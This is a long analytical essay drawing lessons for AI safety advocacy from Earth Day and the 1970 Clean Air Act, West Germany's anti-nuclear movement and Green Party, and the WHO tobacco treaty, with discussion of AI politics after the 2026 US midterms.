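Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, got the idea for Earth Day in 1969 when he read about teach-ins, the campus lectures and debates held by opponents of the Vietnam War. He was flying home from a visit to an oil spill in California, according to the U.S. Senate's *Gaylord Nelson Promotes the First Earth Day*. Fred Dutton, a Democratic strategist, advised him to pick organizers at 40 institutions and direct them from Washington, but Nelson declined, according to an essay by the historian Adam Rome for the history blog Process. Nelson took Representative Paul McCloskey, a California Republican, as co-chair and hired Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old former student president at Stanford, to run a small office. EPA's *The Spirit of the First Earth Day* puts the budget at about $190,000, including $15,000 from Nelson and some union money.

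The office's first plan failed because activist students weren't interested. Hayes had sent regional organizers to the colleges in January 1970, and he recalls in The Daily Climate's *Earth Day 1970* that it was like "running into a brick wall". So the staff went through Nelson's mail, much of it from schoolteachers, churches and community groups, and worked with the people who had written. By April about 1,500 colleges and 10,000 schools had planned events. Two thirds of the members of Congress gave speeches on Earth Day, according to a review of Rome's book on the history site Bunk, but there was no march on Washington. In Albion, Michigan, a geology student named Walt Pomeroy led a cleanup along the Kalamazoo River, and other students sent used cans back to the companies that made them.

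Rome argues in *The Genius of Earth Day* that the event mattered because of the freedom these local organizers had. Each group had to decide what counted as an environmental issue, whom to invite, whose money to refuse and whether to link up with other movements. Many of the organizers were new to the subject and spent months on such questions. Rome thinks this trained them as activists in a way that attending a rally would not have, and he met dozens who were still at work decades later.

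Rome's best evidence is the twentieth anniversary. In 1990 Hayes ran Earth Day again with $3 million, more than four times the 1970 budget after adjusting for inflation, and with consultants who included a man behind a Miller Lite campaign. The national staff tested its messages on focus groups and asked people to pledge to recycle and save energy. More than a million people came to Central Park. Yet no comparable run of laws followed, and Hayes has said that the 1990 event had less impact. Rome blames the central direction, though he concedes that a sequel may never have the force of the original. Another explanation is that the country had plenty of environmental organizations by 1990, so young people who became enthusiastic could join one instead of founding one.

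### What rain can measure

Organizers who lost interest after 1970 are harder to find than those who made a career of environmental work, so Rome's interviews probably overstate how many stayed involved. Pomeroy went on to work for the Audubon Society, but he might have done so without Earth Day. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, avoid this problem by comparing towns where it rained on Earth Day with towns where it stayed dry. Rain that day shouldn't depend on how much a town's people cared about pollution, so if people in the rainy towns later cared less, spoiled events are a likely reason.

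The two economists compared rainfall on April 22, 1970 with answers to the General Social Survey, which asked between 1977 and 1993 whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on the environment. Among people who had been under 20 on Earth Day, 74 percent said "too little." An extra 4 millimeters of rain that day lowered the share by about 3 percentage points. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference. When the economists ran the same test on some 500 other April days from 1968 to 1990, only about 1 percent showed an effect that large. For adults of all ages, the effect disappeared after they controlled for income, education and similar factors. That fits Rome's view that Earth Day mostly changed the young.

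Hungerman and Moorthy also found slightly more carbon monoxide over the next two decades in counties that had more rain on Earth Day, and more birth defects there in the 1980s. These results deserve more caution. Using rain on other April days instead gave a carbon monoxide result as large about 8 percent of the time, and it's hard to see how rain on Earth Day would affect births ten years later.

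The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In a 1973 survey of 1,300 young adults, 4 millimeters of rain lowered the share who remembered joining a demonstration in 1970 by just under 1 percentage point. If rain worked only by keeping people at home, each absence would have had to change three or four people's minds. But most events were teach-ins and cleanups, which few people would have called demonstrations, and bad weather could also have cut short the events that went ahead. Only 48 people in the survey reported joining a demonstration in 1970, too few to settle the question.

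The method also can't show whether Earth Day produced the federal laws, because those laws applied in wet towns and dry ones alike.

### Nixon against Muskie

Some of the change came before Earth Day. In 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects, and President Richard Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. In February he sent Congress a 37-point environmental program. The share of Americans who told Gallup that pollution was among the three problems most in need of government attention rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. Earth Day was therefore partly a result of the concern that people now credit it with creating.

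Earth Day made it riskier for politicians to look weak on pollution. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, who led the subcommittee on air and water pollution, was the Democrat most likely to run against Nixon in 1972. In the report *Vanishing Air*, published three weeks after Earth Day, a team working for Ralph Nader accused Muskie of having gone easy on industry. Nixon had already proposed national air standards. Muskie responded to both men with a bill that required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, a cut federal officials had been considering for 1980. The Senate passed it 73 to 0 in September. The House had passed a milder version in June with only one vote against. Nixon signed the Clean Air Act on December 31 and didn't invite Muskie to the ceremony.

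The legal scholars E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian called this a politicians' dilemma in a 1985 article. Each man might have preferred a moderate law, but if one proposed it, the other could propose a stricter one and take the credit. So both kept proposing stricter laws. Nixon's private opinions support this reading. In April 1971 he told the heads of the Ford Motor Company that environmentalists wanted to destroy the system. He had signed the law because he thought voters wanted it.

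Environmental Action, the group that grew out of the Earth Day office, also put electoral pressure on Congress. In 1970 it named a "Dirty Dozen" of House members with bad environmental records, and seven of them lost. One was George Fallon, chairman of the Public Works Committee, which handled water pollution. The group had chosen members who looked beatable, so some of the seven would have lost anyway. The Senate had voted on its clean air bill before the November election, but the House's negotiators accepted Muskie's deadline for cars in December, when they knew the results.

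Two years later Congress passed the Clean Water Act, which required permits for industrial discharges into rivers and offered cities billions of dollars for sewage plants. Nixon vetoed it as too expensive, and Congress overrode him within a day. Only 12 senators and 23 representatives voted to sustain the veto. Republicans held more than 40 Senate seats and about 180 House seats, but many members of Congress had gone home to campaign. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 passed the Senate 92 to 0, and the House approved the final text 355 to 4.

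Congress would have passed some kind of air pollution law in 1970 without Earth Day, since the existing one was up for renewal and Nixon had sent a proposal. Earth Day more plausibly made the new law strict. Two thirds of Congress had just made speeches about pollution, and without those speeches Muskie could hardly have asked car companies for something they said they couldn't build.

### How the window closed

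The economist Anthony Downs described the pattern in 1972, while it was still going on. The public discovers a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, learns what solving it would cost, and gradually turns to something else. Rome argues that Earth Day's effects outlasted this cycle, and the rainfall study supports his argument for young people. But Congress did follow the pattern Downs described.

The drawbacks of the new laws became visible in October 1973, when Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States. Within weeks Congress approved the Alaskan oil pipeline and barred most further lawsuits against it, ending the delay that lawyers funded by the Ford Foundation had won. Congress also began to postpone the 1975 emissions deadline for cars. The Endangered Species Act had passed easily when members were thinking of eagles and whales. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the act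 barred completion of a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a three-inch fish, and Congress exempted the dam the following year.

Companies were slow to react in 1970. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of chief executives, was founded in 1972, and the number of firms with registered lobbyists in Washington rose from 175 in 1971 to almost 2,500 in 1982, according to Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010). Congress still passed laws on toxic chemicals in 1976 and on abandoned waste sites in 1980, so the opportunity for new laws shrank slowly. The public never turned against the cause. In the rainfall study's surveys, 62 percent of people across all ages thought the country spent too little on the environment, but they cared more about other issues when they voted.

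Earth Day was "bipartisan to an extent that would not be fathomable today", Rome told Harvard Gazette's *How Earth Day moved environmentalism front and center* (2020). AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* dates the partisan split to the 1990s, when climate campaigners tied themselves to Al Gore and lost two fights over badly designed measures, an energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto climate treaty in 1997. It blames fossil fuel companies more than the campaigners, and cautions that one case is weak evidence. Its main advice to people worried about AI is to find allies in both parties early and avoid taking positions on unrelated issues.

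That is sensible, but it may overstate how much choice the campaigners had. Ronald Reagan won in 1980 by running against government regulation in general, and the liberal Republicans who had voted with Muskie were already retiring or losing their seats. Even if environmentalists had made more Republican allies, many of them would still have left Congress.

### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections may have created a similar opportunity for AI legislation. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* (2026) reports that 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Only one of 41 ballot measures to limit data centers failed, but Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of those that passed were in Ohio and that some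 only changed zoning or approval rules.

Other figures make AI look less decisive. In the AP's survey of roughly 100,000 voters, reported in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), about six in ten said AI would hurt society more than help it, but only a quarter called it crucial to their vote. Nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. CBS News (2026) interpreted its exit poll as a judgment on President Trump and the economy, and found that just over half of voters disliked the Democrats too.

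*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) makes the best case that AI moved votes. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 percent opposed a data center in their community, as did 52 percent of Republicans. Opponents were more likely to favor a Democrat for Congress, even after allowing for party and ideology. The survey can't show whether the opposition or the preference for Democrats came first, since voters who had already turned against Trump had a reason to dislike something he praised. The opposition also wasn't mainly about AI. When asked to explain their views, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment and 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its makers. Similarly, the people who picked up litter in 1970 hadn't asked for a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide, but Muskie used their concern to pass a bill that went well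 beyond it. A legislator could do the same with anger about data centers.

Democrats will have the majorities to try. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker in January, said in September that Congress had to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Days later, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the agenda on the first day.

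Jeffries' own priorities look different since the election. *Jeffries Chosen To Lead US House Dems* (Figueroa and Miranda, 2026) lists them as health care costs, immigration and oversight of the war with Iran, with an immigration bill among the first to reach the floor. Lau and colleagues report that he hasn't ruled out a special committee on AI, but that incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Muskie didn't have this problem, because his subcommittee had handled air pollution since 1963 and he had staff and earlier laws to build on when the issue drew attention.

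Congressional investigations are more likely than new laws because they don't need the president's signature. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) have been collecting lawmakers' promises to question technology companies. Many of these concern Nvidia's chip sales to China, immigration surveillance or Google's dealings with schools. Hearings on those subjects could take up much of the time and attention that a safety law would need.

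Nixon also faced a Democratic Congress, so divided government doesn't by itself rule out strong laws. The larger difference is that only one party's leaders are now competing for voters who want AI regulation. Trump says he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", and he can't run again, so he has less to fear from voters than Nixon did. The AI industry was also ready this time, with its own super PACs. Democrats don't have to promise much to look stronger than Trump on AI, and they may even gain more politically from a bill he vetoes than from one he signs. At a party conference in Denver, an organizer whose group backs more regulation said of the Republicans, "I'd rather be us than them", according to 95.5 WSB.

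For the parties to compete over AI safety, a Republican who wants Trump's job or his voters would have to support limits on AI companies. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has distanced himself from Trump's position on AI, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has a bill to make AI developers liable for harm, and Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. If one of them runs for president in 2028 on limits for AI companies, Democrats will have a reason to propose stricter ones. Muskie's example suggests that Democrats would also need a bill ready by then.

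## The West German anti-nuclear movement and the Green Party

Nixon and Muskie competed to be tougher on pollution because they wanted the same voters. Opponents of nuclear power in West Germany had no similar rivalry to exploit, because every party in the national parliament, the Bundestag, wanted more reactors. The opponents occupied building sites, and in 1980 some of them helped found a new party, the Greens. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, and economists still argue about whether that did more harm than good.

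### The vintners of Wyhl

In July 1970 Jean-Jacques Rettig, an Alsatian schoolteacher, read that the French state electricity company planned a reactor at Fessenheim, on the Rhine. He and his wife started a committee with four other families, and more than a thousand people joined their silent march the next spring. The protest soon spread across the river to West Germany, because the state of Baden-Württemberg wanted a reactor near Breisach.

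In *Lokaler Protest im Oberrheintal*, the historian Stephen Milder describes how specific the first complaints were. A group in Freiburg printed a poster showing that the cooling towers would be 50 percent taller than the cathedral spire. In the wine villages, an electrician and a vintner told growers that steam from the towers would form fog, block the sun and leave their grapes too low in sugar for good wine. In one village 1,021 of 1,090 voters signed an objection, and in another 889 of 891 did. A Marxist group in Freiburg dismissed the growers as only writing moralizing letters. The group had a point, since people who worry about fog might accept a reactor somewhere else.

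In 1973 the state moved the reactor project 20 kilometers downstream to the village of Wyhl. The winegrowers kept objecting because Wyhl was still close to their vineyards and they had stopped trusting the government. At a hearing in July 1974, the presiding official skipped topics and left people waiting to speak, so opponents walked out and came back with a black coffin labeled "Democracy". Milder argues in *Greening Democracy* that worries about particular reactors became a broad movement only after officials' behavior made people worry about democracy as well.

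That August, 21 citizens' groups from both sides of the Rhine pledged to occupy the Wyhl site and the site of a planned lead plant at Marckolsheim, in Alsace, as soon as building began. They occupied the lead plant's site in September. On February 18, 1975, some 300 people, most of them middle-aged farmers and vintners, stopped work at Wyhl. Police removed them with water cannons two days later. Hans Filbinger, the state's Christian Democratic premier, blamed outside agitators, but national television broadcast footage of the removal, and viewers could see who the occupiers were. Dieter Rucht, a sociologist who studies protest, told Dialogue Earth that politicians had to take the occupiers seriously because they were "the conservatives' own constituency". On February 23, about 25,000 people rallied, and protesters retook the site and held it until November.

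In *From Wyhl to Wall Street*, Milder (2016) credits the camp with holding these people together. They built a meeting house and a kitchen, and families came on Sundays for coffee and cake. A "community college" in the woods offered talks on nuclear physics and local folklore to audiences of 30 to 400. A pastor from the next village acted as peacemaker. The chairman of the local Christian Democrats resigned his post after police turned a water cannon on a council candidate's wife.

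Under an agreement signed at Offenburg in January 1976, the state and the utility dropped their cases against the occupiers, suspended construction and commissioned new studies. The citizens' groups gave up illegal action and went to court. According to Archivnachrichten's *Ein Meilenstein der Umweltbewegung* (2024), a Freiburg court ruled against the plant in 1977, a higher court allowed it in 1982, and in 1984 Filbinger's successor said the state no longer needed it.

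Kultur gegen die WAA, a project about a later fight over a nuclear reprocessing plant, credits the court more than the occupation, because the 1977 ruling delayed the work until the utility lost interest. But the judges would have been ruling on a half-built reactor if the occupiers hadn't stopped construction first. Electricity demand was also growing more slowly than planners had expected, which made it easier for the state to give in.

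### From Brokdorf to Gorleben

Visitors went home from Wyhl determined to copy it. At Brokdorf, near Hamburg, in November 1976 and at Grohnde the following March, thousands of people tried to storm fenced sites, and hundreds of protesters and police officers were hurt. According to the Environment & Society Portal, these attempts failed because the protesters had not spent years building alliances with local residents and because the police had learned from Wyhl. Ehmke (2020), in *Völkisch grün*, adds that left-wing groups were competing for control of the movement. This competition gave them more reason to appear militant than to fit in with local residents.

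Many citizens' groups then separated themselves from the fighting. When protesters returned to the Brokdorf area in February 1977, the groups that rejected violence held their own rally in the town of Itzehoe, while more militant groups marched toward the site. Both events stayed peaceful, and the Itzehoe rally gave people who opposed the reactor but feared violence a way to protest.

In February 1977 Ernst Albrecht, the Christian Democratic premier of Lower Saxony, chose Gorleben, a village near the East German border, for a reprocessing plant and a nuclear waste store. Farmers led the opposition, and in March 1979 they drove their tractors to Hannover, the state capital. The accident at Three Mile Island happened while they were on the road, and about 100,000 people met them in the city. In May Albrecht said that the reprocessing plant would be safe but that he could not get it through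 politically. Without the accident the crowd would surely have been smaller. But Albrecht also needed farmers' votes, and it would have been hard for him to dismiss their protest as a communist plot.

He kept the plan for a waste store. In May 1980 several thousand people occupied a drilling site near Gorleben and built a village there. When police cleared it a month later, most of the occupiers sat down and let themselves be carried away.

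### Why activists founded a party

Gassert finds in *Kernenergie akzeptabel für die Bevölkerung machen* that most Social Democrats, Free Democrats and Christian Democrats supported more nuclear power until the mid-1980s. So did the public, apart from a large undecided group and people living near nuclear sites. The government thought its critics lacked information and spent 15 million marks over three years on a "citizens' dialogue". Citizens' groups applied for some of the money and used it to run their own seminars, so the program helped the opposition. The government would not consider the moratorium these groups wanted.

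Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* compares four countries by how much access opponents of nuclear power had to the political system and how well the government could carry out its decisions. Sweden's system was open and its government effective, so opponents worked through the parties. France's system was closed and its government effective, while the United States had an open system but carried out plans badly. In West Germany the national parties shut opponents out, but the states issued the licenses and courts could overrule them. Opponents could therefore block a reactor but not change nuclear policy. In Kitschelt's view, a closed system pushes people toward confrontation and, if it stays closed, toward changing the system itself, for instance by founding a party.

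He had only one country for each combination, so he couldn't rule out that other differences among the four might explain the results. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compared 18 wealthy countries and found that public opinion, conflict among leaders and the feasibility of the movement's goal also mattered.

West German electoral law made it practical to start a new party. Parties received Bundestag seats in proportion to their national vote, as long as they won at least 5 percent of it or three districts. Parties with far fewer votes could still receive public money. The state paid 3.50 marks per eligible voter toward campaign costs and divided the total among all parties with at least 0.5 percent of the vote, in proportion to their votes. In the European election of June 1979, a provisional Green list won 3.2 percent and no seats. With about 43 million eligible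 voters, its share came to some 4.8 million marks, far more than the campaign had cost. Activists used the money to build a national party, which they founded in Karlsruhe in January 1980.

In March 1983 the Greens won 5.6 percent of the vote and 27 of 498 seats without coming first in a single district. Under American rules they would have won no seats, and might have helped elect the major-party candidates they liked least. An AI safety party in the United States would have the same problem, which is why donors on both sides of the AI debate spent their money on Republicans and Democrats in 2026. Small parties can win seats more easily under proportional systems. The Dutch Party for the Animals entered parliament in 2006 with 1.8 percent of the vote. But a small Dutch party has little power over AI companies in San Francisco or Beijing.

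### What the party form cost

Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democratic member of the Bundestag, published a bestseller in 1975 about the plundering of the planet. He left his party in 1978 and helped to found the Greens. Within months, left-wing members from the big cities had outvoted him on the program, which included a 35-hour week and looser abortion laws. He lost a bid for the leadership and left, along with many other conservatives. The vintners and students at Wyhl had only needed to agree about one nuclear plant, but a party has to take positions on many other issues, including abortion.

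Some of the conservatives who left were less respectable than Gruhl. Ehmke complains that histories of the movement focus on politically acceptable activists and neglect those on the far right. The conservatives' departure therefore lost the Greens some voters but also spared them some embarrassment.

Those who stayed fought over how to use their seats in parliament. Fundamentalists such as Jutta Ditfurth wanted deputies to speak for the movement and refuse coalitions, while realists such as Joschka Fischer wanted to govern. At first the party made its deputies hand over their seats to successors after two years so that they would not become career politicians, but this also removed them just as they had learned the job. Fischer became environment minister of the state of Hesse in December 1985, in a coalition with the Social Democrats. The coalition collapsed 14 months later in a dispute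 over a plutonium plant, and each camp took the collapse as proof that it had been right.

In August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl accident, the Social Democrats changed their position and called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. The Greens had been taking votes from them, but the accident also frightened the Social Democrats' own supporters, and critics of nuclear power had already gained influence in the party after it lost the chancellorship in 1982.

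In 1990 the western Greens campaigned on climate change while most voters were thinking about German unification. They won 4.8 percent in the west and lost all their seats. Their eastern allies, running separately, won about 6 percent in the east and eight seats. For that election only, a party could enter parliament by winning 5 percent in either half of the country. A joint list would therefore have kept the western Greens in parliament, but they had chosen not to merge until after the vote. The defeat discredited the fundamentalists, and Ditfurth left the next year. In 1998, with 6.7 percent, the Greens entered the national government as the Social Democrats' junior partner.

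### The phase-out and its price

The new government negotiated with the utilities instead of ordering them to close their plants. The law that followed in 2002 banned new reactors and let existing ones produce a fixed amount of electricity, equal to about 32 years of operation each. Many activists thought this was much too slow. In 2001 the Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, had asked party members not to block a waste shipment to Gorleben, discouraging the kind of protest that had created the party.

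In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel shut the oldest reactors within days. Two weeks later the Greens won 24 percent of the vote in Baden-Württemberg, the state Filbinger had governed, and a Green became premier there. In June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. After Russia cut its gas deliveries, the government kept the last three running until April 15, 2023.

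In 2019, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how power plants would have operated if Germany had not closed reactors after Fukushima. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from some 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

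Defenders of the phase-out reply that it belonged to a larger bargain. The same government that made the deal with the utilities also guaranteed prices for wind and solar power, and renewable sources grew from about 6 percent of German electricity in 2000 to more than half in 2023. But the price guarantees survived Merkel's 2010 extension, so they didn't depend on early closures. Defenders also argue that Europe caps total carbon emissions from power plants, so extra German coal meant less carbon elsewhere, but this doesn't help people who breathe the soot from that coal.

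The strongest reason to close a reactor is the risk of a disaster. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large releases of radiation, or about one per 7,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have a 0.14 percent chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €200 billion, about what Japan's government expects to pay for Fukushima, the expected loss would be under €0.3 billion a year. Even if it cost five times as much, the expected loss would be below the low estimate of the phase-out's cost. The calculation leaves out the dread of living near a reactor, which the people at Wyhl could reasonably count. Even so, closing coal plants first would probably have saved lives. But the movement had spent 35 years organizing against reactors, and no government could easily have put coal first.

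Campaigners who won a pause on AI would face a similar argument. Economists could estimate the value of the medicines or economic growth the pause had delayed, but nobody could show that it had prevented a catastrophe.

### Data centers as building sites

Campaigns against data centers are the closest match in AI politics to the Wyhl protests. Many take place in conservative rural areas, begin with worries about water or noise, and turn into complaints about democracy when residents learn that officials have signed secrecy agreements with a developer.

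Wyhl offers some evidence that residents can stay involved after a local win. The growers near Breisach had in effect won in 1973, when the state moved the reactor away, and many of them went on to fight it at Wyhl. After the Offenburg agreement, according to Archivnachrichten, protests became noticeably smaller but the citizens' groups stayed active. One of them, BI Weisweil (2012), published its own history of the struggle 37 years after the occupation. However, these are the groups that lasted, and nobody counted the people who dropped out. The groups also had reason to stay alert, since a court could still have revived the plant as late as 1982.

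Something similar happened in Tucson, Arizona, where the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the site of a large data center. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer switched to a design that needed far less water and arranged for electricity from the local utility. Opponents followed the project to the state's utility regulator, which approved the power contract that December. They stayed involved because the council vote had not stopped the project. If the developer had moved to another state, most of them would have had no practical reason to continue.

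Wyhl's lasting influence came partly from its visitors. Buses arrived daily in the summer of 1975, and people from Berlin and Luxembourg went home to start or join campaigns. Petra Kelly, a frequent visitor, later co-founded the Greens. Organizers who want data center fights to help build a national movement could invite outsiders to the hearings as well as trying to keep residents involved.

At Wyhl, though, the local and national disputes were about the same technology. Someone who had attended the lectures in the woods already knew why a reactor at Brokdorf might be dangerous. A resident who studies a data center's water permit learns nothing about whether people can control the AI models that run there. AI safety advocates who want her support on that question would have to make the case separately. The local campaign's meetings would be a good place to do it, since her neighbors already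 listen to outside experts on water and electricity there.

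## Civil society in the WHO tobacco treaty

Campaigners against smoking wanted an international treaty, unlike the growers around Wyhl and their allies in Alsace, who fought the same plants from both banks of the Rhine without needing one. As cigarette sales fell in North America and Western Europe, the tobacco companies expanded in Asia, Africa and the former Soviet bloc, where laws were weaker. In May 2003 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the first treaty they had negotiated through the organization. A coalition of campaign groups from rich and poor countries had followed the talks throughout.

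### General duties first

Governments that join a framework convention accept general duties and agree to keep meeting. They negotiate the details later, in guidelines or in protocols that each country can join or refuse. Governments had protected the ozone layer this way. Their 1985 convention limited no chemicals, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set a schedule for cutting them. Reluctant governments can join early because joining commits them to little, and campaigners can use the regular meetings to ask for more. However, governments may never agree on the details.

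The tobacco treaty is more specific than most conventions of this kind. It uses "shall" for duties and "should" for advice. For example, health warnings shall cover at least 30 percent of the main sides of a cigarette pack and should cover at least half. Taxes are probably the most effective measure, but each government kept the right to set its own rates. In 2012 the member countries added a protocol against smuggling, which took effect in 2018.

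WHO members called for a treaty in 1995, but little happened until Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, took charge of WHO in 1998. Negotiators held six sessions in Geneva between October 2000 and February 2003. The treaty took effect in February 2005, ninety days after the fortieth country ratified it, and 181 countries had joined by 2018.

### The Framework Convention Alliance

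Campaign groups, many of them British and North American, set up the Framework Convention Alliance in 1999, and it had about 200 member organizations by the end of the treaty talks. *Civil society and the negotiation of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Mamudu and Glantz, 2009) reconstructs the alliance's work from archives and interviews. It concludes that the alliance's newsletter, public shaming of governments and work with the press changed the positions countries took. Glantz was a campaigner, so this conclusion needs checking against other accounts.

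Negotiating sessions lasted one or two weeks, and delegates often split into working groups that met at the same time. A poor country might send one health ministry official, who could attend only one group. Alliance members sat in on the open meetings, wrote short briefings on what a clause would do, and handed out a daily bulletin covering meetings that delegates had missed. The bulletin also announced two awards, the Orchid for a government that had helped the treaty and the Dirty Ashtray for one that had obstructed it. New Zealand received the Dirty Ashtray in 2025 for its views on vaping.

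Delegates can usually bargain in Geneva without anyone at home noticing. The alliance e-mailed its members reports of what their governments had said, and the members could take them to a newspaper or a minister. When delegates moved the hardest bargaining into closed sessions, the alliance had to rely on friendly delegates for news of the talks.

Northern charities paid most of the bills, including airfares for campaigners from Africa, Asia and Latin America. *WHO FCTC* (Huber and Arendt-Manning, 2025) reports that in 2000 the American group Action on Smoking and Health told a new employee, Laurent Huber, to do everything he could for the treaty, and that the group supported the alliance. The tobacco companies were using a growers' association to argue that the treaty would ruin poor countries. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* describes how they hoped the association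 would persuade governments to ask for an economic assessment, which would have delayed the talks. The alliance's southern members could answer the claim about poor countries better than northern lobbyists could.

The arrangement also caused friction because the groups that paid the airfares had the most say over what the alliance did. A separate network, led by the American group Infact, worked with organizations in the Global South and focused on the conduct of the tobacco companies.

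Campaigners also had to decide how much to give up to keep the United States in the treaty. Thomas Novotny, the head of the American delegation, stepped down in 2001, reportedly unhappy that the new Bush administration had softened its positions. Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, then reported that the delegation had backed 10 of 11 changes requested by Philip Morris. By February 2003 several large American health groups were telling the American negotiators to go home. The United States accepted the final text anyway and signed it in May 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate, where it would need a two-thirds majority. Accepting a weaker text to keep the United States in would therefore have gained the campaigners nothing, though they couldn't know that in 2003.

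### Advertising and trade

The alliance's claim to have influenced the treaty is strongest for the article on advertising. It wanted a complete ban. The United States, Germany and Japan opposed one, and the drafts the chairman circulated before the last session did not include one. The final text requires a comprehensive ban within five years, with an exception for countries whose constitutions don't allow one.

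African governments had an equally good claim to credit for the advertising ban. They negotiated as a bloc and had been asking for a ban since 2001. South Africa and Thailand already had their own. Brazil, a large tobacco exporter, supplied both chairmen of the talks. *Brazil and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* describes how Brazil set up a commission of nine ministries in 1999 to agree on a single position, which kept the trade and agriculture ministries from undercutting the health ministry in Geneva.

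*State Support*, a commentary on global health campaigns, goes further and argues that governments funded and directed WHO to help create the alliance so that it would press for approval of the treaty. If so, the alliance was partly a way for governments that wanted the treaty to put pressure on reluctant ones. It could still have changed minds with government backing, but Canada, Brazil and Thailand would then deserve some of the credit that Mamudu and Glantz give to campaigners.

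The second result was the removal of a clause that said tobacco measures must not discriminate arbitrarily in international trade. The companies opposed the treaty, but Mamudu (2009), in *Tobacco Industry Activities to influence the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, found that they supported this one provision. A company could have used it against almost any new law. The alliance wanted a clause that put health above trade, but negotiators never adopted one. In the preamble, the parties declare only that they are determined to give priority to their right to protect public health.

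Campaigners can take some credit for the deletion of the industry's trade clause. The clause had also become harder to defend after trade ministers declared at Doha in November 2001 that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting health. After the deletion, the companies worked to keep out any explicit trade provision, so they were also partly responsible for the final treaty not having one.

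Leaving conflicts with trade agreements out of the tobacco treaty did less harm than campaigners feared. In 2010 Philip Morris International brought a claim against Uruguay under an investment treaty over rules that required warnings on 80 percent of each pack and allowed only one version of each brand. Arbitrators ruled for Uruguay in 2016 and treated the tobacco treaty as evidence that Uruguay's rules were reasonable.

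### Keeping companies away from policy

Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. American lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. In 2000 a WHO inquiry used the documents to show that the companies had spent years trying to undermine the WHO, sometimes through secretly paid consultants. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet the companies only as far as regulation requires, publish what happened, and refuse partnerships and gifts.

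The treaty's protections against industry interference are weaker in practice. In the Solomon Islands, tobacco company staff turned up unexpectedly at the health ministry to discuss a new tobacco law. The advisers who describe the visit in *Supporting Pacific Island Countries to Strengthen Their Resistance to Tobacco Industry Interference* were in the country to help officials resist that kind of pressure. Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, reviewed 17 of the treaty's articles and found that measures against industry interference were among the least used. Some governments were also in the tobacco business, and China's delegation included officials from the state cigarette monopoly.

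AI regulators would find such a rule harder to follow. A finance ministry can tax cigarettes without advice from Philip Morris, but a government that wants to test an unreleased model has to get it from its developer and will probably need the developer's engineers to explain it. Officials could still publish records of their meetings with companies and refuse to let companies pay for research on the rules.

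### Whether the treaty reduced smoking

*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, BMJ, 2019) tested whether the treaty made world cigarette consumption fall faster, using figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that together smoke over 95 percent of the world's cigarettes. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and the fall did not speed up after the treaty was adopted in 2003. The result was the same when counted from 1999 or from the year the treaty became binding on each country.

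The researchers also built a model that predicted each country's cigarette consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and human development. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than the model predicted. But the model was so imprecise that only a gap of at least 364 cigarettes, about one a day for every adult, smoker or not, would have ruled out chance by the usual standard. The treaty could therefore have had a modest but useful effect that this method would have missed.

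The world total also combined two opposite trends. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in poorer countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues point out that countries joining the European Union had to adopt strict tobacco laws, while rising incomes made cigarettes affordable elsewhere. They also suggest that companies facing stricter laws in rich countries may have marketed harder in poor ones. If so, the treaty shifted some smoking from rich countries to poor ones.

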